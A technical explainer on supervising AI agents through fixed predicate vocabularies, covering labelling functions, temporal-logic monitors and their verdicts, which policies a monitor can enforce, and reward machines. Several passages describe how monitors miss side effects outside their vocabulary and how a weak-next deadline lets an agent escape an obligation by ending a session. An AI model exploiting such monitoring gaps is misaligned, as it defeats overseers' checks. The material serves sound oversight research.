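# Monitoring AI agents through a fixed set of human-chosen predicates

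## Predicates, labels and traces

Monitoring through fixed predicates is a way to train and supervise artificial agents using a short list of yes-or-no statements about the world. People write the list before the agent runs. It might contain "the robot is at the office" for a delivery robot, or "the customer has received a refund" for a customer-service program built on a language model. At every step, another program decides which statements are true, and every reward, veto or alarm depends on those answers.

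Reinforcement learning and runtime verification both rely on the method. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and designers use the predicates to specify what earns reward. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, checks programs as they run and raises an alarm when one breaks its specification. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) present it as a lightweight complement to model checking, which explores a complete model of the system in advance. The two fields use some different terms, but they share the same basic parts, and a small example contains all of them.

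### The office robot

The example starts from a floor plan in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). A robot moves up, down, left or right across a grid of cells. It picks up coffee by stepping on a cell with a coffee machine, delivers it by stepping on the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations. The original list has eight statements, which also cover the mail and four marked locations, but this task needs only the three about coffee, the office and decorations.

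Now suppose there is a stack of papers on the floor, in a doorway on the shortest route, and nobody put papers on the list. A robot that rolls through the doorway scatters them, while going around takes a few extra steps.

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the robot. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. Here it records which cell the robot occupies, which decorations are whole, and whether the papers are stacked or scattered. An *action* is one of the moves available to the agent. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a step. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model consisting of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward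 function, a discount factor for later rewards, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability does not depend on anything that happened earlier.

### From what happened to what the labels record

A *predicate*, which logicians also call an atomic proposition, is a statement about the current situation that is either true or false. The *vocabulary*, written AP, is the finite set of predicates that a reward or monitor may refer to. For the robot, AP = {coffee, office, decoration}, where "coffee" means that the robot is currently at a coffee machine, not that it is carrying a cup.

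The link between the world and the vocabulary is the *labelling function*,

L : S × A × S → 2^AP.

The labelling function L takes the state before a step, the action, and the state after, and returns the set of predicates that hold, called the *label* of the step. The notation 2^AP means the set of all subsets of AP, so three predicates allow 2³ = 8 labels. In the office example only four occur, because no cell is two special places at once. Some researchers, including Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, define L on single states instead. A single state is enough to determine whether "the vase is broken" holds, but not always whether "the robot has just broken the vase" does, which requires comparing two moments.

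Labels are sets because one event can make several predicates true at once, which is easy to overlook with software agents. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) check the tool calls of language-model agents. One call can both give a record a location and open a channel to another organisation, so they put all the resulting facts at a single time point. A monitor that gave each fact its own time point would silently stretch every time window in its rules.

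A *trajectory* is everything that happened in a run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, including what no predicate describes. A *trace* is the sequence of labels that the trajectory produces. The route below comes from a history and its trace in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026). The papers at cell (4, 5) are added here. No decorations break during the run.

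| Step | Action | State afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | Robot at (4, 6); papers stacked | { } |
| 1 | left | Robot at (3, 6), the coffee machine; papers stacked | {coffee} |
| 2 | right | Robot at (4, 6); papers stacked | { } |
| 3 | down | Robot at (4, 5); papers scattered | { } |
| 4 | down | Robot at (4, 4), the office; papers scattered | {office} |

The first three columns are the trajectory, and the last is the trace: { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}. At step 3 the robot disturbs someone's papers, but the label is the empty set, as at step 2. The same walk through an office with no papers gives the same trace, so the two runs are *label-equivalent*.

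Labelling is meant to lose some information of this kind. The grid has 12 × 9 = 108 cells, so even with every decoration whole there are 216 combinations of robot position and paper condition, and L reduces them to four labels. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) make this reduction part of their definition by requiring far fewer possible labels than states. The standard theory, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues give it, requires only that the labels keep enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. The office meets that condition because the reward depends only on coffee, office and decoration, so the trace shows whether the robot has earned its reward for coffee. But the condition ties the labels only to the reward as somebody wrote it down, so it can hold even when the trace omits something that the people in the building care about.

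### Finite-state machines

The last label in the table, {office}, would be the same if the robot had arrived without coffee, so the reward for the task can't depend on the latest label alone. It must also depend on whether the robot visited the coffee machine first. The usual way to track this is with a *finite-state machine*, which has a finite number of internal states, is in one of them at a time, and moves between them by fixed rules as inputs arrive.

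Bollig gives the definition of one standard kind, the Moore machine. It has a finite set of states Q, an initial state ι, a transition function δ : Q × Σ → Q, and a function λ that attaches an output to each state. Here Σ is the set of possible inputs, and for a machine that runs on labels Σ = 2^AP. The states of the machine are separate from the states of the world. For the coffee task, four of them are enough:

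- *Waiting* is the initial state. A label with "decoration" in it moves the machine to *failed*; otherwise a label with "coffee" in it moves the machine to *carrying*.
- From *carrying*, a label with "decoration" in it again leads to *failed*, and otherwise a label with "office" in it leads to *done*.
- *Done* and *failed* are final. Any label not mentioned leaves the machine where it is.

On the trace in the table, the machine passes through the states waiting, waiting, carrying, carrying, carrying and done. The only information it keeps about the run is its current state.

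The outputs determine what the machine is for. If they are 1 for acceptable traces and 0 for others, it is a deterministic finite automaton. If they are rewards, it is a reward machine. If they are verdicts such as "violated" or "undecided", it is a monitor. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, combines a machine of this sort with a model of the environment. Designers need not draw the states by hand. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, software can translate variants of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never a decoration until the office", into these machines. Specifications written in different notations can thus all take the form of finite-state machines.

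Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that because a reward machine has finite memory, it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as the number of times the robot has visited a cell. It can express the patterns that computer scientists call regular languages, which cover sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, and these are enough for most tasks. The machine is also limited by its input. Every transition responds to some subset of {coffee, office, decoration}, so adding states would not let the machine react to paper.

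### Why people work this way

Written rules over a short list of predicates have several advantages over having a learned model or a human reader judge an agent from the full record of its behaviour. The most basic is that people can read the rules. In a diagram by Toro Icarte and colleagues, one arrow carries the condition "office and not decoration" and a reward of 1, and someone who has never trained a neural network can look at it and object. The agent can benefit too. If the learning algorithm has access to the machine in the diagram, it can use the fact that the task has two stages, instead of treating reward as a number from a black box.

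Rules in a formal language also have exact meanings, so software can check them. A model checker uses a model of the system to determine whether a rule holds on every possible run. A monitor can check the rule without a model, but only on the current run.

Kekatos and colleagues make the fullest practical case for this kind of monitoring. They consider language-model agents in military staff work, such as planning medical evacuations, where the obligations are already written and binding. Vendors supply the models and update them on their own schedule, so the buyer cannot retrain a model that misbehaves. But the buyer does control the interface between the model and the systems it acts on. In the simulations Kekatos and colleagues ran, a monitor at that interface takes microseconds per event. When it refuses an action, it reports the clause and the kinds of evidence behind the refusal, which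 an operator can use if they have to answer for the decision later.

The last attraction is reuse. When Kekatos and colleagues moved their framework from medical evacuation to supply convoys, they wrote roughly forty lines of new content, mostly names for places and release domains, lists of cue words, and a map from the new tool names to the old operations. They left the logic and the enforcement code unchanged. They conclude that a second domain "costs a vocabulary rather than an implementation". This is a strong engineering result, but it also shows that the burden has moved to the vocabulary and the program that evaluates it, which now contain almost everything specific to the new setting.

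Building that program can take a lot of work. Parac and Ardon note that engineers usually have to write a labelling function by hand for each environment, often with access to a simulator's internal state, which a camera in a real building does not provide. In their system, a language model writes the predicates from a description of the task, and a vision-language model decides from images which of them hold. This saves labour but introduces mistakes, which they handle by keeping a probability for each state of the reward machine. The system still relies on a list of predicates, and once the language model has written it, the reward machine has no other input.

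### Wrong labels and missing ones

A trace can have two kinds of flaw that look similar but need different fixes. A *labelling error* occurs when a predicate in the vocabulary is given the wrong truth value. A *missing predicate* occurs when the vocabulary has no predicate for something that matters.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues give an example of the first. Two of the 108 cells in their office have coffee machines. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. If the robot stands once on each cell, the sensor should fire an average of 1.98 times at the two real machines and 1.06 times at the 106 other cells. When it fires, the chance of coffee is therefore 1.98 / 3.04, or about 65%. About a third of its alarms are false because coffee machines are rare. On a false alarm, the reward machine moves to *carrying*, and the robot can then collect its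 reward at the office with no coffee. But the designers know that the sensor needs to detect coffee correctly, so they can measure its error rate, buy a better one, or carry the uncertainty forward as a probability.

The set has no predicate for the stack of papers, and none of those remedies addresses this. Every label in the table is already correct, so perfect sensors for coffee, office and decoration would produce the same trace. There is also no error rate to measure for a predicate that nobody wrote.

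Whether a list is missing a label depends on what people want from the list. Varricchione and colleagues call a set of labels adequate for a goal when, roughly, the best way of reaching the goal passes through labels on the list. In their example, an agent in a game world can build a bridge from wood and iron or a rope bridge from wood and grass. Without a label for grass, a reward machine built from the list cannot represent the rope bridge, so the agent may take a longer route than it needs. The example of the papers is harder because the list is adequate for delivering coffee, and the harm lies outside that goal.

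One monitor can also receive as ordinary input something that another has no predicate for. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes two monitors on the same agent workflow. The first checks the agent's steps against a temporal rule about approvals and checkpoints, while the second receives only the destination and text of a report. The second catches a content error that the first monitor's observations can't reveal, but it misses absent and out-of-date approvals, which the first can check. Adding a second vocabulary helped in this case because someone had already anticipated both kinds of mistake.

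Often nobody has chosen a predicate for a side effect in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observes that side effects are typically hard to identify at design time when they don't stop the agent from finishing its task. The scattered papers are an example, since the agent still delivers the coffee and receives its full reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) concludes that without a general way to avoid needless changes to the world, AI systems will be confined to narrow domains where a designer can list everything they should not do. The office's three predicates miss the papers on the floor, even though the office looks like such a domain. If we have only the labels, we need to know how much a correct trace can establish about a run, and what happens to the things it omits when an agent is optimizing hard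 for reward.

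## Temporal-logic specifications and the verdicts a monitor can give

A specification determines which traces are acceptable, and the standard notation for writing one is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). Computer scientists introduced it in 1977 to specify concurrent programs, which may run indefinitely, so its original form describes infinite traces. A variant called LTLf, with the f for "finite", describes runs that end, such as a coffee delivery or a customer-service session. The definitions below come from De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

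### Next, until, eventually and always

An LTLf formula combines predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Number the labels of a trace from 0 to *last*. Then, at position i:

- A predicate p is true if the label at i contains p.
- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both φ and ψ are.
- X φ is true if i < last and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

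A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The same rules apply to infinite traces, without the bound *last*. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) have their usual definitions. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates true U φ, and "always φ", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. "Eventually" includes the present, so F office is true when the robot is already at the office.

On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is, so people also use a *weak next*, ¬X ¬φ, which is true there. Finiteness changes the meaning of some other formulas more. On an infinite trace, GF office means that the robot visits the office infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the robot is at the office at the last step, and FG office means the same thing.

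 A formula copied from a textbook on infinite traces can therefore turn into a different requirement.

### Compiling the office task

The robot's task, as a formula, is

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The left half requires the agent to visit a coffee machine and to visit the office at the same step or later. The right half rules out a broken decoration at any step.

One way to turn the formula into a finite-state machine is *formula progression*, which rewrites the formula after each label into a new formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The office task needs only two equivalences, where Xw is the weak next:

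F φ = φ ∨ X F φ  and  G φ = φ ∧ Xw G φ.

"Eventually φ" means that φ holds now or "eventually φ" holds at the next step. "Always φ" means that φ holds now and, if there is a next step, "always φ" holds there too.

If the first label contains "decoration", G ¬decoration is false, and so is the whole formula, whatever comes later. If the label is empty, the formula stays the same. If the label is {coffee}, the part in brackets reduces to F office. The robot could also visit a coffee machine again later and then go to the office, but any trace in which it does so also satisfies F office, so that alternative is redundant. This leaves F office ∧ G ¬decoration. Once the robot reaches the office, only G ¬decoration remains. No label leads to any other formula, so the machine has four states.

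| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Transitions | Accepts if the trace ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | "decoration" to failed; otherwise "coffee" to carrying, or to delivered if "office" also holds | No |
| Carrying | F office ∧ G ¬decoration | "decoration" to failed; otherwise "office" to delivered | No |
| Delivered | G ¬decoration | "decoration" to failed | Yes |
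| Failed | false | None | No |

On the robot's earlier trace, { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, this machine ends in delivered, so it accepts. If the robot then leaves the office and runs over a vase two steps later, the trace gains { } and {decoration}. The machine stays in delivered for one step and then moves to failed, so it rejects the longer trace.

The hand-drawn machine for the coffee task would accept both traces, because its *done* state is final and nothing the robot breaks after the delivery changes the result. The instruction "Bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations" fits either machine, so whoever writes the formula has to decide whether breakage after the delivery counts.

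Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), this automaton is often small in practice, but its worst-case size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For scale, 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion at n = 5. Translating LTL on infinite traces to deterministic automata is also doubly exponential in the worst case, according to *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026). A monitor that uses progression doesn't have to build the whole automaton, because it can store just the current formula.

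Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that progression gives the right answers as long as the software detects every formula that has become impossible or certain to hold. Practical simplifiers may miss some, which can delay an alarm. No trace can satisfy F office ∧ G ¬office, for example, but a simplifier that only tidies up "true" and "false" would leave the formula unchanged until the robot reached the office.

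### What part of a trace can settle

G ¬decoration is a *safety property* because every infinite trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. F(coffee ∧ F office) is a *liveness property* because every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. No finite prefix can therefore refute it, since a robot that hasn't fetched the coffee after a thousand steps may still do so. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The office formula already has this form.

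According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a monitor for a safety property can report only a violation or an inconclusive result, because satisfying the property takes an infinite trace. The absence of alarms can be weak evidence that the property holds. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to move through a simple grid world and examined the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, so a monitor for G ¬collide would have raised no alarm. A verification tool then found, for each of the five, inputs on which it could collide.

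Some liveness properties, such as F coffee, can be confirmed by a finite prefix but never refuted by one. A single visit to a coffee machine confirms F coffee. A property is called *co-safety* if, whenever it holds, some finite prefix confirms it. Bollig calls a property *monitorable* if every finite prefix has some finite continuation that would confirm or refute it. The table applies Bollig's classification to the office example and to a rule about refunds.

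| Formula | Meaning on an infinite trace | Can a prefix refute it? | Can a prefix confirm it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬decoration | The robot never breaks a decoration | Yes | No | Yes |
| F coffee | It visits a coffee machine at least once | No | Yes | Yes |
| ¬office U coffee | It visits a coffee machine, and does not visit the office before that | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GF coffee | It visits a coffee machine infinitely often | No | No | No |
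| X coffee ∨ GF coffee | It is at a coffee machine at the second step, or infinitely often | No | Yes | No |
| G(refund → F confirmation) | Every refund is eventually confirmed | No | No | No |

The fifth formula shows why the definition covers every prefix. If the second label contains "coffee", the monitor can confirm the formula at once, but otherwise it will never reach a verdict.

The refund rule is an ordinary thing for a business to want, but it is harder to monitor because no prefix can determine whether the agent satisfies or violates it. After any prefix, the agent might send confirmations forever, which would satisfy the rule, or issue refunds forever without confirming any, which would violate it. Amjad and colleagues give the same argument for requests and acknowledgements.

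### Four verdicts

If a session has an end, the rule is easier to handle. An LTLf formula is either true or false of a completed trace, but a monitor needs finer distinctions while the run is still going on. The office formula is false of the trace {coffee} and true of {coffee}, {office}, so a monitor that answered "violated" after the first label would have to take it back after the second. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines four verdicts for this purpose:

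- *Permanently satisfied*: the trace so far satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
- *Currently satisfied*: the trace so far satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- *Currently violated*: the trace so far violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- *Permanently violated*: the trace so far violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

A monitor can determine the verdict by checking whether the automaton's current state is accepting and whether a state of the opposite kind is still reachable. For the office task, the verdict is "currently violated" in the waiting and carrying states, "currently satisfied" in the delivered state, and "permanently violated" in the failed state. The robot can never get "permanently satisfied", because it could always break something later. A designer also can't treat "currently violated" as an alarm,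 because a robot carrying the coffee to the office gets that verdict.

The monitor must evaluate the formula as a whole, because the verdicts on its parts don't always determine the verdict on the whole. Amjad and colleagues show why with an example of the form F coffee ∨ F ¬coffee. Before the first label, each half is undecided, but the whole is certain to hold. In F coffee ∨ F office, both halves and the whole are undecided.

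Under the four verdicts, the refund rule starts as currently satisfied. A refund changes it to currently violated, a confirmation changes it back, and the monitor never gives either permanent verdict. A monitor that intervenes only on permanent violations will therefore never intervene on this rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks the tool calls of language-model agents. At the end of a session, its monitor reminds the agent of any confirmation it still owes and records a failure if the agent does not send it. This works only if sessions end, and the customer may wait a long time if they end late.

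The other remedy is a deadline. If the confirmation must come within two steps of the refund, the rule is

G(refund → (confirmation ∨ X confirmation ∨ XX confirmation)),

and a finite prefix can refute it. Somebody has to choose the number of steps, and also what happens if the session ends early. With the ordinary next, an agent that issues a refund and immediately ends the session has broken the rule. With the weak next it has complied, so an agent could escape the duty to confirm by hanging up.

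### What a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is different from preventing it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it reads each step just before a program takes it and can respond only by stopping the program.

The monitor observes only a single run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. This excludes secrecy requirements that compare several runs. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far even if the next step would fix it, because the program might halt before taking that step. Finally, the monitor must reject every unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

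In Schneider's example, a seller must serve a customer who has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller provide the service. In the office, a monitor that could predict which moves would break a decoration could stop the robot from making them, but stopping the robot would not get the coffee delivered.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". If nothing has been delivered by the third tick, the run is still acceptable and the monitor must let it continue, but it cannot then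 prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

Schneider notes that a deadline counted in the program's own steps is enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps and so cannot miss the deadline. For refunds, the monitor could enforce such a deadline by halting the agent just before it ran out of steps, but the customer would still have no confirmation.

Monitors that can edit actions can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then release them once the whole series is acceptable. For example, it could hold each refund until the agent had also written the confirmation, then let both through.

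This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that if a program does anything, it must eventually perform an audit.

This can fail when obligations overlap. Suppose the vocabulary has separate predicates for the refunds and confirmations of customers A and B, and the agent always issues a new refund to one of them before confirming the other's. Every refund gets its confirmation, but after the first refund at least one confirmation is always outstanding, so the monitor never releases anything. Limited memory is another constraint. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a result that a monitor with finitely many states can enforce only some of the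 properties that finite automata can express.

A monitor that holds back an action must also be able to simulate its result convincingly. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot hold back an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. Refunds may have the same problem. If the agent needs a reference number from the bank to write the confirmation, the refund has to go through first.

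### How exact is a formal specification?

People often recommend formal specifications because they are unambiguous. This is true in one respect, since any two correct monitors for LTLf will agree on whether a trace satisfies a formula. English explanations are less reliable, even in De Giacomo and Vardi's own paper. It explains φ₁ U φ₂ as φ₁ becoming true at some point and φ₂ holding until then, which is the reverse of its formal definition. Suppose the formula is ¬send U approval, and the agent does nothing at the first step and sends a message at the second, with no approval. Under the English explanation, the trace satisfies the formula immediately because the agent is not sending at the first step, but under the formal definition the trace violates it. A reader who notices the conflict can settle it by consulting the definition.

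The definition doesn't guarantee that the formula expresses what its writer wanted. The refund rule has a single predicate for confirmations, so the trace {refund}, {refund}, {confirmation} satisfies it even if the two refunds went to different customers and only one of them received a confirmation. A designer can find this mistake by running the automaton on a few traces and checking the results.

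Errors in the link between labels and the world are harder to find with proofs and tests on traces. Schneider discusses an automaton that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton enforces this policy only if the predicate "Send" is true whenever the program sends a message. The definition of "Send" must therefore cover every way to send one, and there may be many, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the definition omits one, messages sent that way will not appear in the trace, and neither a proof about the automaton nor a test on traces will reveal the omission.

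Even careful definitions of the same predicate can differ. One company might count a refund as confirmed when the agent's email tool reports success, and another when the customer's mail server accepts the message. If the tool reports success but the server rejects the message, the first company's monitor reports that the rule is satisfied and the second's reports that it is violated. Both monitors have evaluated the same formula correctly, and LTL cannot determine which definition of "confirmation" is right.

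## Reward machines

The finite-state machine that checks a coffee delivery can also train a robot to make one. Designers attach a number to each transition, and the robot receives that number as reward when the machine makes the transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced these *reward machines* in 2018. The simple kind is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ ∈ U is the state in which the machine starts.
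- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. It can be empty if the task never ends.
- δᵤ : U × 2^AP → U ∪ F is the transition function.
- δᵣ : U × 2^AP → ℝ is the reward function.

When the machine is in state u and the label of the current step is σ, the robot receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and the machine moves to state δᵤ(u, σ). The episode ends when the machine reaches a terminal state.

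For the office task, U = {waiting, carrying}, u₀ = waiting and F = {done, failed}. The transitions are the same as in the hand-drawn machine for the coffee task. Moving from *carrying* to *done* gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. On its earlier walk, the robot then receives the following rewards.

| Move | Label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
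| left | {coffee} | waiting | carrying | 0 |
| right | { } | carrying | carrying | 0 |
| down (scatters the papers) | { } | carrying | carrying | 0 |
| down | {office} | carrying | done | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the fourth move counts for 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the *return* of the episode.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a general kind of reward machine, in which each machine state outputs a reward function of s, a and s′ instead of a number. This kind can penalize a robot for something outside the vocabulary, such as the force it applies to its joints. Most of their tasks need only the simple kind.

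### Pairing the world with the machine

The final move in the table earns a reward of 1, but the same move would earn 0 if the robot had no coffee. The reward therefore depends on the history as well as on s, a and s′. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends on the current step alone.

The remedy is to treat the pair (s, u) as the state, where s is the state of the world and u the state of the machine. While u is not terminal, this *product* has the transition probabilities and rewards

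p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise;

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

Neither formula refers to anything before the current pair, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. The machine's state records whether the robot has been to a coffee machine, which is the only fact about the past that the reward depends on. Including this state makes the problem larger, because the two non-terminal machine states turn the office's 216 combinations of robot position and paper condition into 432 pairs.

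A policy for the product chooses actions based on the full pair (s, u). The robot's actions can therefore depend on the condition of the papers, which is part of s, even though its reward cannot.

### Three ways to use the machine's structure

Q-learning on the product estimates the return from each action in each pair of environment and machine states, and improves these estimates as it receives rewards. It uses the machine only to supply those rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose three methods that also use the machine's transitions.

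*Reward shaping* adds payments along the way, since a robot that earns nothing until it delivers coffee may wander for a long time before it learns anything. The method gives each machine state a number Φ(u), called its potential, and changes the reward of a step to

r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where γ is the discount factor. A theorem from 1999 guarantees that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To choose the potentials, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the best return available from each machine state if the agent could pick any label it liked. That is 0.9 from *waiting* and 1 from *carrying*. They make the potentials −0.9 and −1, with 0 for terminal states.

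After discounting, the additions total 0.9 over every complete episode, whatever the robot does, although the individual rewards look strange. The robot receives 0.09 for a step on which the machine stays in *waiting*, 0.1 for a step on which it stays in *carrying*, and 2 for a delivery. Breaking a decoration gives 0.9 from *waiting* and 1 from *carrying*. The total for the delivery in the table rises from 0.729 to 1.629, and the total for an episode in which the robot breaks a vase on its first move rises from 0 to 0.9, so delivering coffee is still better by 0.729.

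*Counterfactual experiences* let the robot learn from each step as if the machine had been in other states. If the robot enters the office before it has found any coffee, the machine is in *waiting* and the reward is 0. The robot's action would have had the same effect on the world if the machine had been in *carrying*, but δᵤ and δᵣ show that the machine would then have moved to *done* and given a reward of 1. The method computes such an experience for every state in U and gives them all to the learning algorithm. By the time the robot first finds coffee, it has learned something about how to reach the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every pair.

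*Decomposition* trains a separate policy for each useful transition, such as the one from *waiting* to *carrying*, and a higher-level policy that chooses which transition to attempt next. Each lower-level policy gets a bonus for completing its own transition, so it learns to do that as fast as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. The method can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy. For example, the office has two coffee machines, and the robot will go to the nearer one even if using the other would make the whole trip shorter.

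### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods on problems that were small by the standards of 2020. In the office, they ran 60 trials in which a robot practised four tasks in turn. Q-learning with counterfactual experiences soon did all four optimally, well ahead of Q-learning on the product alone. Decomposition learned faster at first but ended up with worse routes. The gap over plain Q-learning was much larger in a grid world based on Minecraft, where the tasks are longer and rewards rarer.

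They also trained a simulated running robot with six joints, using a standard algorithm for continuous control. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, the robot finished about nine laps with counterfactual experiences and six with decomposition. With decomposition, it ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while with counterfactual experiences it learned to brake. Without either method, the robot was no better than random after 30 million training steps. Decomposition worked better on a second task, running past a chain of intermediate points to a distant goal. The robot reached the goal in under 90 steps with decomposition, while counterfactual experiences gave unreliable results.

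The extra learning takes computing time. A run on a single office task took 2.5 seconds with plain Q-learning, 11.9 with counterfactual experiences and 16.1 with decomposition. Reward shaping sped up Q-learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the continuous problems.

### Who writes the machine?

In those experiments, people wrote both the reward machines and the labelling functions. This is laborious, and a machine can also be too strict. If it requires getting the mail before the coffee, the best policy for the machine may be a poor way to do the task. Varricchione and colleagues address this by using planning software to find every partially ordered plan for a goal and combining the plans in one machine. They prove that the best policy for the combined machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan.

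Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward machines. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, a description and a picture of each task. GPT-4o produced the reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state. Agents trained with these machines solved three long puzzles with keys and doors on which ordinary deep Q-learning made no progress. In a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, they learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The policy also received a numerical encoding of the current instruction, which let an agent carry out a new combination of familiar subtasks without more training.

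It is harder to tell how often such machines are correct. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several open models write machines and labelling code for 1,000 tasks, and found that larger models did better. But another language model judged the results, and it may miss the same mistakes. Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing generated machines with ones written by experts. Of the 120 generated machines, 114 gave the same results as the experts' machines on every trace, and the other six were malformed. They also trained agents with the experts' machines, and these agents had success rates of 95% to 100% on four grid-world tasks, against at most 34% for three methods without reward machines. Those rates are not evidence about the generated machines, which were not used in the training.

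In every run, the language model also produced all the predicates that the experts had considered necessary. This is reassuring if the experts' list is complete. If the experts had left out the papers, a model that also left them out would still match their whole list.

Other researchers have extended what a machine can do with its labels. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, which overcome the limits of finite memory. A machine with a counter can reward an agent for visiting A any number of times, then B, and then C exactly as many times as A. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) achieves a similar gain with a language designed for monitors, which has its own memory. Either extension would help a robot that needs to keep count, but a counter can only count events that somebody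 has put in the vocabulary.

### Learning a machine from traces

Sometimes nobody can write the machine, but the agent can observe its rewards. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show how to learn the machine and the policy together:

1. Start with a guess at the machine, and let the agent learn with it.
2. Record the labels and rewards of each episode. If the guessed machine would have paid different rewards for those labels, save the episode as a counterexample.
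3. Find the smallest machine that agrees with all the saved episodes, make it the new guess, and continue.

Suppose the robot goes straight to the office in one episode and gets a reward of 0 there. In another episode, it visits a coffee machine first and gets a reward of 1 at the office. A reward machine with one state must always give the same reward for the label {office}, so it can't fit both episodes. Two states are enough, one for before the robot visits the coffee machine and one for after. The algorithm thus learns to distinguish *waiting* from *carrying* without anyone describing the difference.

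Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the saved episodes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Xu and colleagues translate the question into a logical formula and give it to a solver, trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For larger problems, they use a faster method that starts with one state for each recorded prefix and merges states as long as the result still fits.

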